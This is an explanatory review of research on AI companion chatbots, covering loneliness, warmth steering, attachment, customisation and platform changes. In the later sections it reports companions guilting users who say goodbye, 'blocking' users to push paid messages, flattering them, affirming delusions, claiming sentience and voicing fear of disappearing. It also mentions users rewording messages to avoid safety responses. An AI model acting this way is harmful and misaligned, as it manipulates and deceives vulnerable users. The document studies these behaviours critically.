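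In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group of 362 only answered questions about their loneliness. On average, those who talked to the companion were 5.9 points less lonely after a conversation than before it. They were also clearly less lonely afterwards than the comparison group on four of the seven days. But loneliness gradually fell over the week in the comparison group too, so there is no sign that the daily relief led to a lasting reduction.

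De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companions relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. App Store reviews of Replika fit this explanation. Nearly a fifth mentioned loneliness, and 22% of those also mentioned feeling heard, compared with 6.5% of all reviews. Most of the reviews that mentioned loneliness were positive, but people who stay with an app and review it are not a fair sample of everyone who tried it.

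### Does the relief last?

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the university in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed as a caring friend, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers measured loneliness at the start and end of the two weeks, so a brief lift after each chat would not count as a reduction in loneliness.

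Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, which agrees with the shorter experiments. But two weeks later, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media. This was despite Sam expressing more empathy than the human partners. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people also need to give support, and a chatbot doesn't need any. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately. The difference may also be partly because students could meet a fellow student in person.

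*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This gives some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

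Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a much larger trial, in which 981 people and a chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. They varied whether people used text or voice and whether the conversations were personal. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which means relying on a companion for support in a way that is hard to reduce or that displaces other support.

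The reported results changed between versions of the paper. A summary by OpenAI, whose staff took part in the research, reflects an early version, in which non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. In the latest version, none of the assigned conditions has a significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so this last finding is only a correlation, and lonelier people may have talked for longer.

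### A trial of five levels of warmth

Unlike these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when someone makes the same companion warmer or colder. It uses a steering vector for a trait called "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims feelings and experiences, talks about itself and shows interest in the user as a friend would.

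To find the vector, the researchers collected pairs of replies to the same messages, one relationship-seeking and one aloof. Training then searched for a direction that made the first kind of reply more likely when added and the second kind more likely when subtracted. During a conversation, the adjustment is simple:

h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, v for the vector and λ for the strength of the setting. At λ = 0, people talk to the ordinary model, Llama 3.1 70B. The trial used two warm settings, +0.5 and +1, and two cold ones, −0.5 and −1. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed about equally coherent.

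The researchers could have written five character definitions instead of steering the model, but participants might have overridden them by asking it to behave differently. In a test, simulated users asked models to change their manner halfway through a conversation. Models following written instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Steering made the experiment more reliable, but it also removed the control that companion users normally have.

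The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each was randomly assigned to one of the five settings and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on summaries of earlier conversations. Of those who started the conversations, 91% reached the last one.

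Another 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session and answered a final survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so comparisons within each group are stronger evidence than comparisons between the two groups.

### Appeal fell while attachment grew

Participants rated their model after every session and their attachment to it every week, on scales from 0 to 100.

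| What participants rated | Warm settings minus cold settings, in points | What happened over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell at every setting, faster at warmer ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose at every setting, faster at warmer ones |

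As the weeks passed, people with a warm model enjoyed it less but felt sadder at the end of each week, while those with a cold model slowly came to like it more and felt less sad. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", a distinction from addiction research, where people can crave something that no longer gives them much pleasure.

Excitement also falls in good marriages, so its decline here isn't worrying in itself. The researchers are concerned because people in good marriages come to feel better understood, whereas these participants came to feel less understood. Their evidence for growing attachment has a weakness. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people can be a little sad to lose something without being dependent on it.

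The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, participants could leave immediately or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had only one session. But overall, people with cold models said goodbye about as often as people with warm ones, perhaps because some were curious how a businesslike model would respond.

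Participants with warm models also said they were 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later, so repeated contact seems to matter. It is unknown whether these participants went on to use AI companions.

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship were strongest at moderately warm settings rather than the warmest one. A company that wanted to keep its users attached would therefore do better with a moderately warm companion than an extremely warm one. Many assistants may already be fairly close to that level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale and found that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their Llama model set to λ = 0.28.

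Given these results, ratings from a user's first few conversations would favour the warm model by much more than ratings from the fourth week. A company that trains mainly on early ratings could therefore make its model warmer than its long-term users would like.

Warmth alone may not have caused all of this. When the researchers turned the vector up, the model's score on their measure of sycophancy also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial didn't use settings that extreme, but participants may have liked the warm models partly for their flattery.

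### What does "one extra person in 23" mean?

To see how many individuals showed the split between liking and wanting, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant. If someone's liking for the model went down over the month while their sadness at the end of each week went up, they counted as showing signs of dependency. The researchers then compared how common this pattern was in different groups, using a figure from medicine:

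number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the pattern in the exposed group − share in the comparison group)

In the latest version of the paper, this number is 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, which means that about 43 more people in every 1,000 would show the pattern with a warm model than with a cold one. The number is also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. The more striking figure of one in 11 applies only when people who had emotional conversations with a warm model are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

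| Comparison | One extra person in | Extra people per 1,000 | Extra people per 1,000 in an earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm model instead of a cold one | 23 | 43 | 50 |
| Emotional topics instead of political ones | 23 | 43 | 36 |
| Both together instead of neither | 11 | 91 | 83 |

The last row is probably closest to real companionship, since people tend to tell a warm companion about their lives. The versions differ too little to change the conclusion, but enough that 23 is only an approximate figure.

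These people are in addition to those who would show the pattern anyway. In the earlier version, 23.4% of all participants showed it. If the warm and cold groups were about equally far above and below that average, roughly 256 people per 1,000 would have shown the pattern with a warm model and 212 with a cold one. Most of the people who showed it with a warm model would then have shown it with a cold one too.

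The word "harm" also overstates the evidence. A participant could count as harmed if their liking fell from 80 to 76 and their sadness rose from 20 to 24, which few doctors would call dependence. The figure shows that the setting affected how people's feelings developed, but not that 43 in every 1,000 users of a warm companion become addicted.

### No benefit to wellbeing

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health. Compared with cold models, warm ones changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations and social health by +0.05, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

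This null result is more informative than one from a small trial because the margins of error are narrow, from −0.10 to +0.06 for emotional health and from −0.04 to +0.13 for social health. A large average effect of warmth over four weeks, good or bad, is therefore unlikely. Warm models put people in a slightly better mood during a conversation, by 2.9 points, but this advantage shrank over the month.

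However, the trial had no group that used no AI, so comparing warm and cold settings could not show whether every setting made people slightly more or less lonely. The closest substitute is the group that had a single session. In an earlier version of the paper, people who had political conversations for a month had better emotional health than this group, by 0.16 standard deviations, while people who had emotional conversations for a month did not differ from it. The researchers suggested that emotional conversations with an AI might take time from something more useful without doing direct harm. The comparison is weak evidence because people were not randomly assigned to the single-session or month-long study. In the latest version's summary, the researchers report only that four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit.

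Giving the model memory, in the form of summaries of past conversations, made it no more engaging, likeable or helpful, and did not measurably change people's wellbeing. It moved them slightly towards seeing the model as a friend, by 3 points, compared with 14.5 for the warm settings. A month of short, scheduled chats creates little shared history, which may be why memory mattered so little here when many companion users care about it. Someone who has confided in the same companion for two years has much more to lose if it forgets.

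### Following people who chose their companions

Surveys of real users avoid the artificial setting of a trial. The best known, from Stanford, covered 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but about half described a character as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Over 80% of the donated chat sessions involved seeking emotional or social support, so a survey that asked only about motives would have missed most of this use.

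*People With AI Friends Feel Worse* found that people who used AI characters mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing. It reports a correlation of −0.47, where −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation. That is unusually large for this kind of survey, but the figure may be a regression coefficient, which can't be interpreted the same way. Heavy use was more strongly associated with poor wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. People who shared more sensitive information with the characters also tended to have lower wellbeing, although confiding in other people is usually associated with higher wellbeing.

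A single survey cannot show which came first, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later, when 439 replied. People who had used characters intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship and telling them personal things a year later, even after accounting for how much they had done so at the start. Some people apparently begin using characters for entertainment and later come to use them for companionship.

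How intensively people used characters at the start had no direct link to their wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use. Continued use had a small link to lower wellbeing through reduced in-person contact. Each additional standard deviation of use at the second survey went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with other people in person, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing for each standard deviation of use.

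Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact with people mainly explains the link between companions and lower wellbeing, but their evidence for this is weak. The part of the link that contact did not explain (−0.06) was three times as large as the part it did, although it fell just short of statistical significance. They also measured in-person contact only once, in the second survey, so they can't tell whether talking to characters led people to see less of their friends or whether people started talking to characters after their friends moved away.

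The result is even less certain because 63% of participants dropped out. Most were no longer active on the recruitment site, so the researchers couldn't reach them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used characters less intensively than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure, but nobody knows how the people who dropped out were doing.

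*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026, *Psychological Science*) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. The repeated surveys allowed the researchers to examine whether changes in companion use came before or after changes in loneliness.

The answer depended on how loneliness was measured. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected later.

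Dunn, who was also the senior author of the texting trial, suspects that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she finds it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, and more surprising that doing so could make them lonelier. This second effect rests on one question and did not appear on the better measure, so it needs confirmation. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. PsyPost reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that the study was observational, so something else, such as a divorce, could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

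### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | Who decided how people used the chatbot | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute experiment | Researchers | Other ways to spend 15 minutes |
| Two-week student trial | Researchers | Texting a student or writing a journal |
| Four-week trial of text and voice | Researchers chose the type; users chose the amount | Other kinds of chatbot use |
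| Four-week trial of five settings | Researchers | Colder or warmer versions of the same model |
| 12-month studies | Users | Less use, or none |

These studies address different questions, so several of their results can be true at once. Talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is a month later. It can also be better than sitting alone but worse than texting a classmate.

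The surveys show worse results than the experiments partly because lonely people seek out companions. Suppose companion users start with an average loneliness of 55 out of 100, other people have an average of 40, and using a companion lowers loneliness by 3 points. A survey would find users at 52 and everyone else at 40, so companions would seem to make people lonelier even though they helped. Researchers can adjust for earlier loneliness, as Zhang and colleagues did for wellbeing, but not for everything that leads a person to look for a companion.

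Surveys of current users can also make companions look better than they are, because people who feel worse after a few weeks may delete the app and never be counted. The remaining users will include many people it works for, and some who want to quit but find it difficult.

### Who benefits?

Averages can hide opposite effects on different people. If a companion in a trial made 100 of 1,000 users much less lonely, made another 100 lonelier by the same amount and had no effect on the other 800, the average change would be zero even though 200 people were strongly affected.

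Some evidence suggests that the effects differ between users. In the Stanford survey, intensive users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful scored well on wellbeing, while those with small social networks who came for companionship did not. OpenAI reported that in the four-week trial of text and voice, people who became attached easily or saw the chatbot as a friend were more likely to fare badly. These are correlations, and people who are already content with life might find it easier to see their use as meaningful.

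*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and proposes that companions intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in. This would explain why users of the same product give such different accounts of it. But it could also fit any outcome, because improvement and decline would both count as amplification. The idea would be easier to test if it predicted which users would improve.

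In the 21-day trial, participants who most wanted to connect with others tended to see the companion as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with people. The word-game group showed no such pattern. This suggests one way a companion could affect someone's social life, but the effects were self-reported, and the researchers could not assign how much each participant wanted to connect.

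Isolated people may have the most to gain from companions, even though they do worst in the surveys. Dunn points out that university students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might be more valuable to isolated older adults. For someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, the relevant comparison is with the "doing nothing" group in the 15-minute experiment, whose loneliness rose. No study here followed such people for months with a fair comparison group.

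Other evidence suggests that some users get both help and harm from the same companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes earlier research in which users valued emotional validation and the chance to rehearse social situations. But a comparison with similar non-users found increases in several kinds of distressed language among the users. People who feel comforted by a companion can still be getting worse, and asking them whether it helps may not reveal this.

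These trials are also too small to provide much evidence about rare, severe harm. If a companion contributed to a crisis in one of every 10,000 users, a trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no cases. Among a hundred million users, the same rate would mean 10,000 crises.

### Having a setting and choosing it

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could not choose or change their model's warmth, so the trial shows how a setting affects an average adult who is given it, not how it affects those who choose it. People who turn up a companion's warmth are likely to differ from those who leave it alone. They may be lonelier and so more easily attached, or they may know from experience that a friendly tone helps them open up.

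Being able to change the setting could also matter. A user who finds a companion too clingy can turn the setting down before it does much harm, whereas a trial participant had to put up with it for a month or leave. But users might keep adjusting a companion until it has the moderate warmth that people find hardest to give up. Shaping a companion may also itself create attachment, an effect that no trial of assigned settings can detect.

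A new trial could separate these effects by letting half of its participants choose how warm their companion is. Each person in the other half would be assigned the setting chosen by someone in the first half, including any later changes. Both halves would then have equally warm companions, so any difference in loneliness or dependence would come from having the choice.

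## Does shaping a companion deepen attachment, and what happens when it changes?

People often value things more when they have worked on them. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect, after the furniture that customers assemble at home. A related feeling, psychological ownership, is the sense that something is "mine". It tends to grow when people control a thing, know it well and put effort into it. Companion users do all three when they write a character, correct its replies and edit its memory. If Ines spends a month working on Oskar's jokes and his years on the ferry, she may become more attached to him than she would to an identical captain that a stranger wrote.

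But customising and attachment could be linked for reasons other than the effort involved. A customised companion may simply suit its user better, and someone who is already attached to a companion has more reason to customise it. To show that the effort itself creates attachment, researchers would have to assign some people to customise a companion and give others an identical one ready-made.

### Designing a companion's picture

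The closest thing to such an experiment is a small study, *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), in which 162 US adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot called Kagami. One group saw no picture of it, another picked an animal from a gallery, and a third described an animal, such as an owl in reading glasses, for an image generator to draw. The researchers also varied the chatbot's writing style. It stayed the same for half of the participants. For the other half, a program analysed the user's last five messages before each reply and prompted the model to match their style.

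People who had designed their own picture rated their rapport with the chatbot at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who had picked one. The rapport questions covered feeling a strong connection and feeling that the chatbot cared. This difference fits the idea that making something creates a bond, but rapport in the group with no picture did not differ clearly from that in either other group. Designing a picture may have raised rapport, or picking one from a gallery may have lowered it. Those who picked one also talked more about the AI itself, which could help explain lower rapport because people don't usually become close that way.

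The result could also be due to chance. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, including trust and engagement, and the kind of picture had a clear effect only on rapport. Even if the kind of picture affected none of the outcomes, the probability of at least one result this strong in seven tests could be as high as 9%.

Participants found the chatbot with the fixed style more satisfying and more personal than the one that secretly mimicked them, and even rated it as better at adapting to them (4.14 against 3.74). Brandt and Wang suspect that small shifts in style between replies made the mimicking chatbot seem incoherent, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, people want a companion's character to stay the same unless they change it themselves, and an unannounced update would bother them for the same reason.

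Spending ten minutes with an animal picture is very different from spending a year with a companion whose whole history the user has written. The experiment also measured only how people felt about one short chat, not their attachment.

### What people who customise an AI say about it

Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 people in the US and UK why they had customised an AI in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions or a character of their own. Most had used ChatGPT. Of all participants, 83% were motivated by better practical help and 40% by emotional support or companionship.

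Some said that customising had made them feel closer or more attached to the AI. They liked having something that nobody else had, and one compared seeing the result to watching their children do well at school. Others felt that the effort they had put in gave them some responsibility to maintain, refine or keep using the AI. This sense of duty is odd, because an ordinary companion needs no upkeep. If Ines ignores Oskar for a month, nothing happens to him, but she may still feel that she has neglected him.

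About 70% of participants later changed their first version, and 41% involved the AI in its own design. Most who involved it wanted technical advice on their instructions, but some thought that the AI, as a friend or partner, should have a say in who it was.

Many participants felt no such bond. One said it was the same system underneath, whatever shell they put on it. Another had made the AI colder on purpose to feel more in control, and 19% wanted it to disagree with them more. So customising an AI can also help people keep an emotional distance from it. A few people worried about dependence, including one who had noticed that they now thought of asking the AI for something to do before trying to come up with an idea themselves.

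These answers show that some people connect their effort with their attachment, but the answers can't establish that the effort caused it. Participants were responding to a question about how customising had affected the relationship, which encourages people to report an effect, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't customised. Most participants also used the AI mainly for practical tasks, so they may be less attached than typical companion users.

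Skjuve and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its mistakes. This is harmless when a companion forgets a birthday but more worrying when it insults its user, because someone who made the companion may put up with more.

### Which roles go with signs of addiction?

The kind of character a user wants might matter more than the work of making it. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with a companion in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, and to assign each companion one of ten roles. Friends (36%) and romantic partners (31%) were the most common, followed by coaches (13%). Rarer roles included therapist, soulmate and guardian (a companion that warns its user away from harm).

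The model then screened for six signs from a standard account of behavioural addiction: constant thoughts about the activity, using it to change one's mood, needing more and more of it, distress without it, damage to the rest of one's life, and failed attempts to stop.

Using a companion to change one's mood was the most common sign for every role. Romantic partners and soulmates stood out for dominating users' thoughts (29% and 32%). Surprisingly, damage to the rest of the user's life came up most often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), which sound like more sensible choices, compared with 17% for friends.

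These percentages don't establish that an AI coach is more addictive than an AI boyfriend. People tend to ask a coach for help with work, goals and relationships, so the posts may mention trouble in these areas because the trouble led them to the coach. The percentages also seem to describe how the signs were divided within each role. If so, life damage could make up a large share of the signs for coaches partly because romance-related signs, such as longing, make up a small share.

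The researchers also set a low threshold for a sign of addiction. One woman wrote that she had sent her companion a picture of a burrito and was now blushing and distracted at work. The researchers give this as an example of two signs of addiction, but such behavior is also common early in a romance. In a check of 40 examples, the model's labels for addiction signs matched people's 80% of the time, so labeling errors could affect the comparison between roles, where the differences are small.

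This correlation suggests that platforms shouldn't monitor only romantic roles on the assumption that practical ones are safe. It doesn't show whether turning a girlfriend into a coach would reduce a user's dependence, because the people who choose each role differ in ways that Reddit posts don't reveal. Agarwal and colleagues also didn't record who had shaped the companion, so their results can't show whether shaping it made addiction more likely.

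### Steering to create, keep and recover a companion

Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people whose accounts show how attachment and shaping can reinforce each other. None had set out to find a romantic partner. They began with job applications, creative writing or curiosity, and the romance came later. Several wrote custom instructions, often with the companion's help, only after its personality had taken shape in conversation. For them, at least some of the attachment came before the deliberate shaping, which is the reverse of the IKEA effect.

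Maintaining an established relationship took work. People saved milestones and descriptions of the companion in documents, and regularly removed outdated entries because the model could hold only a limited amount of information. One interviewee kept a statement in which her companion had described himself as "wire-borne", in case she needed to remind him who he was.

Users had more work to do when a company changed the model or its guardrails. Many interviewees repeated "anchor" phrases from earlier conversations to bring the old personality back, which is reasonable because a model continues the text it is given. One wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off a safety response. Others added a note that they knew the relationship was a simulation. When none of this was enough, people copied their instructions and memory documents to Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer.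 One person said their companion was much the same after moving to Grok, but "maybe a little less poetic".

Some people would not steer their companions, or did so as little as possible. They preferred to discover a companion rather than design one and, out of respect, asked it to choose its own name. One felt that forcing a companion past its limits would be like hacking it. This reluctance makes sense even if a companion has no wishes to respect, because "I love you" means less from a character you have just edited to say it. Interviewees also found companions more authentic when they disagreed, and some remembered being "called out" as a milestone in the relationship.

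But a user who refuses to write instructions still shapes the companion. Everything the user says becomes part of the text that the model continues, and some of the companions that "chose" their own names based them on the user's traits. A user who believes the companion developed by itself may not notice how much of it reflects them.

Users who were reluctant to steer their companions seem to count against the theory that work creates the bond. One of the interviewees least willing to steer, who had encouraged her companion to define himself, still moved him to Claude after ChatGPT changed. If deliberate design were the main source of attachment, people like her should have found it easier to let go. But they had spent a lot of time talking with their companions, which may count as work too. Lee and colleagues interviewed too few people to settle the question, and recruited them from communities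 where strong attachment is normal.

### When the company changes the companion

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt the companions were no longer the same individuals. According to *Disrupted Companionship*, earlier research found that users mourned their companions and that the users' mental health got worse. But the change also seems to have protected users whose companions had kept making sexual advances after being asked to stop.

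OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o. Some users felt they had lost a partner. Lee and colleagues report that people missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, and that one described the companion as "lobotomized". In the Reddit community they studied, posts had been getting slightly more positive before the launch. Afterwards they became slightly more negative each week, rather than dropping sharply on launch day. Some people preferred the new model, including one who was glad that her companion no longer agreed with everything she said.

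These are two of 30 such events that the researchers behind *Disrupted Companionship* collected from 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

| What changed | Example | Events |
|---|---|---|
| The companion, its model or the whole service disappeared | Soulmate shut down | 11 |
| Users could have or keep less conversation | Chai showed some users only their last 14 days of chats | 7 |
| The company restricted what companions could talk about | Character.AI limited romance for teenagers | 5 |
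| A new model changed how companions behaved | Character.AI introduced PipSqueak 2 | 4 |
| Users lost one way of reaching the companion | SpicyChat's app left Apple's App Store | 2 |
| A feature disappeared | Replika removed erotic role-play | 1 |

Half of the changes were made for safety or legal reasons, 11 for commercial reasons and five as part of ordinary product development (one change had two reasons). In 20 cases the platform gave users no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

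### How much distress do these changes cause?

The researchers could measure what happened after 19 of the events. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities devoted to the platforms, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software estimated how many of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and separately scored grief-related language. The researchers tracked the same measures in communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for news that upset everybody, such as a war or an election.

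Their model predicts the level of distress on each day:

η = α + βt + λx + θD + ψDt

- η is the expected level of, say, anxious language on day t, where day 0 is the day of the change.
- α is the usual level in that community, and β is the trend that was already under way.
- x is the level in the comparison communities on the same day, and λ is how closely the companion community follows them.
- D is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on.
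- θ is therefore the sudden jump when the change happens, and ψ is how much the daily trend shifts afterwards.

For an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety jumped by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These increases are relative, so if 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterward. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95% range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Stress began to ease within the two weeks.

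The averages combine events with very different effects. When a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal language rose 46% more than when it only made the companion less convenient or less pleasant. The odds of loneliness rose 35% more. Loneliness also rose 49% more when the platform offered no practical help. Much of this extra distress faded over the following days, though two weeks is too short to tell how people fared in the longer term.

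Reddit posts can't be used to diagnose users. A user who writes "they killed him" about a deleted companion might be grieving, angry or joking, and software that counts words and short phrases can mistake one for another. People who rarely post may also turn up only to complain, which would make a community sound more distressed even if nobody's mood had changed. The study mostly covered changes that users had protested against, so the average update is probably much less upsetting than the ones studied. Still, the size of the increase in measured distress depended on what users had lost, as one would expect if at least some of the distress was real.

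None of this evidence shows that shaping a companion makes losing it worse, because nobody recorded how much each user had shaped theirs. It does fit what users say about loss. When Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users in an earlier study described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere. A user who has kept the character definition and memories can use them to rebuild the companion.

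### When the user wants to leave

Users can lose a companion they want to keep when a company takes it away, and they can also face pressure from a companion when they try to end a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025) had a language model play users on six companion apps. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user said goodbye, for example with "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some companions objected that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the user's leaving would hurt the companion, and some pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

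A user who has exchanged only a few messages with a companion has barely shaped it, so the pressure must come largely from the model, the app's instructions or the ready-made character. A companion can therefore be clingy even if the user didn't write it that way.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports interviews with 16 people who had dated AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. One woman had to keep swearing that she loved her companion, but it never seemed convinced. When another woman decided to delete the app after her exams, her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". She logged in again years later for the study, and it told her it had missed her.

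Such messages are more effective when the user feels a duty to the companion. Someone who regards it as a tool can ignore a plea to stay, but someone who feels responsible for its happiness has to decide whether to abandon it. The interviewees often comforted the companion and did what it said it wanted. In Lee and colleagues' study, companions expressed panic or a fear of disappearing when a platform changed, and their users worked harder to save them. A language model playing a devoted partner can easily produce such lines without feeling fear, but they still give the user a strong reason to act.

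Some of this pressure also makes money for the company. One companion, playing a boyfriend, would "block" the user after a quarrel, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him. The researchers call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns because they use people's impulse to build and look after relationships for the product's benefit. They couldn't see the companies' instructions or training, so they can't tell which of these behaviours a company intended. A jealous character may start quarrels because jealous characters do that in novels. The company still profits, and it could stop the character from blocking people who have run out of free messages.

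Shaping a companion could make leaving easier. A user could write in the character's definition that it says goodbye cheerfully and never asks them to stay. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works. The users who most need such a line may be the least willing to add it, because a companion that doesn't mind them leaving can seem not to care.

### Is the attachment itself a harm?

In most of the cases above, there would be little wrong with the user's attachment if the companion never changed, begged or insulted anyone. The Replika and GPT-4o users were upset about losing their companions, and the young woman with the farewell message was upset by what her companion wrote. Grief doesn't show that a relationship was bad for someone, since people also grieve for their dogs. Kirk and colleagues' trial is consistent with this: a month with a warmer model increased some measures of attachment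 without a clear effect on wellbeing.

Some harm would remain even with this ideal companion. A person may spend evenings with it that they would otherwise have spent with friends, or may want to cut down and find they can't. They may also feel obliged to look after it and spend a lot of time doing so, though it needs no care and no one benefits. Some users do report this kind of emotional dependence, which is harmful whether or not the companion changes. But the studies of customisation give little reason to think that shaping a companion usually leads to dependence, and some people shape theirs specifically to avoid it.

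The evidence therefore better supports the view that attachment makes other harms worse. Attached users are hurt more by an update, find a companion's plea to stay harder to refuse, and may forgive treatment they shouldn't. This is still a serious problem because the other harms are common. Companies change their products all the time, often without warning, and some companions pressure users who have barely met them. Someone can spend two years on a companion that the company can alter overnight.

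Shaping may add to that investment, but it also gives the user some protection against losing the companion. A person who has written the character and kept the memories can take them elsewhere, which may not be possible with a company's ready-made companion. This is good for someone who was happy with the companion. But if someone had been trying to leave, the end of the service might have been the easiest way out, and a saved character definition makes it easy to go back.

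## How can a companion that follows its user contribute to serious harm?

A companion can hurt someone by agreeing with them when they badly need somebody to disagree, even if it never insults them or begs them to stay. Suppose Ines comes to believe that her colleagues are reading her private messages, and she tells Oskar.

1. Ines states the belief.
2. Oskar takes it up. Training has usually rewarded his model for agreeable replies, so he may well tell her she is right to be careful.
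3. Ines rewards him. She thanks him, tells him more, or regenerates the one reply that doubted her.
4. The conversation now contains a worried Ines and an Oskar who believes her. His next reply continues from there, so he is likelier to agree again, perhaps adding a suspicion of his own.

The loop can stop at any step. Oskar may ask for evidence, Ines may close the app, or a friend may change her mind. The loop can also help her, for instance if she keeps telling Oskar that she wants to drink less. It is most dangerous when the belief or wish is harmful and she has stopped discussing it with anyone else.

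### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds on to despite strong evidence against it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs contained signs of delusional thinking. Many believed that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery, such as faster-than-light travel. Where the model is known, it was mostly GPT-4o rather than a companion app, but all 19 people expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, so it had become a companion too.

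Besides agreeing with users, the chatbots attributed grand significance to them or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, though this may be because people are more romantic in conversations they are already enjoying.

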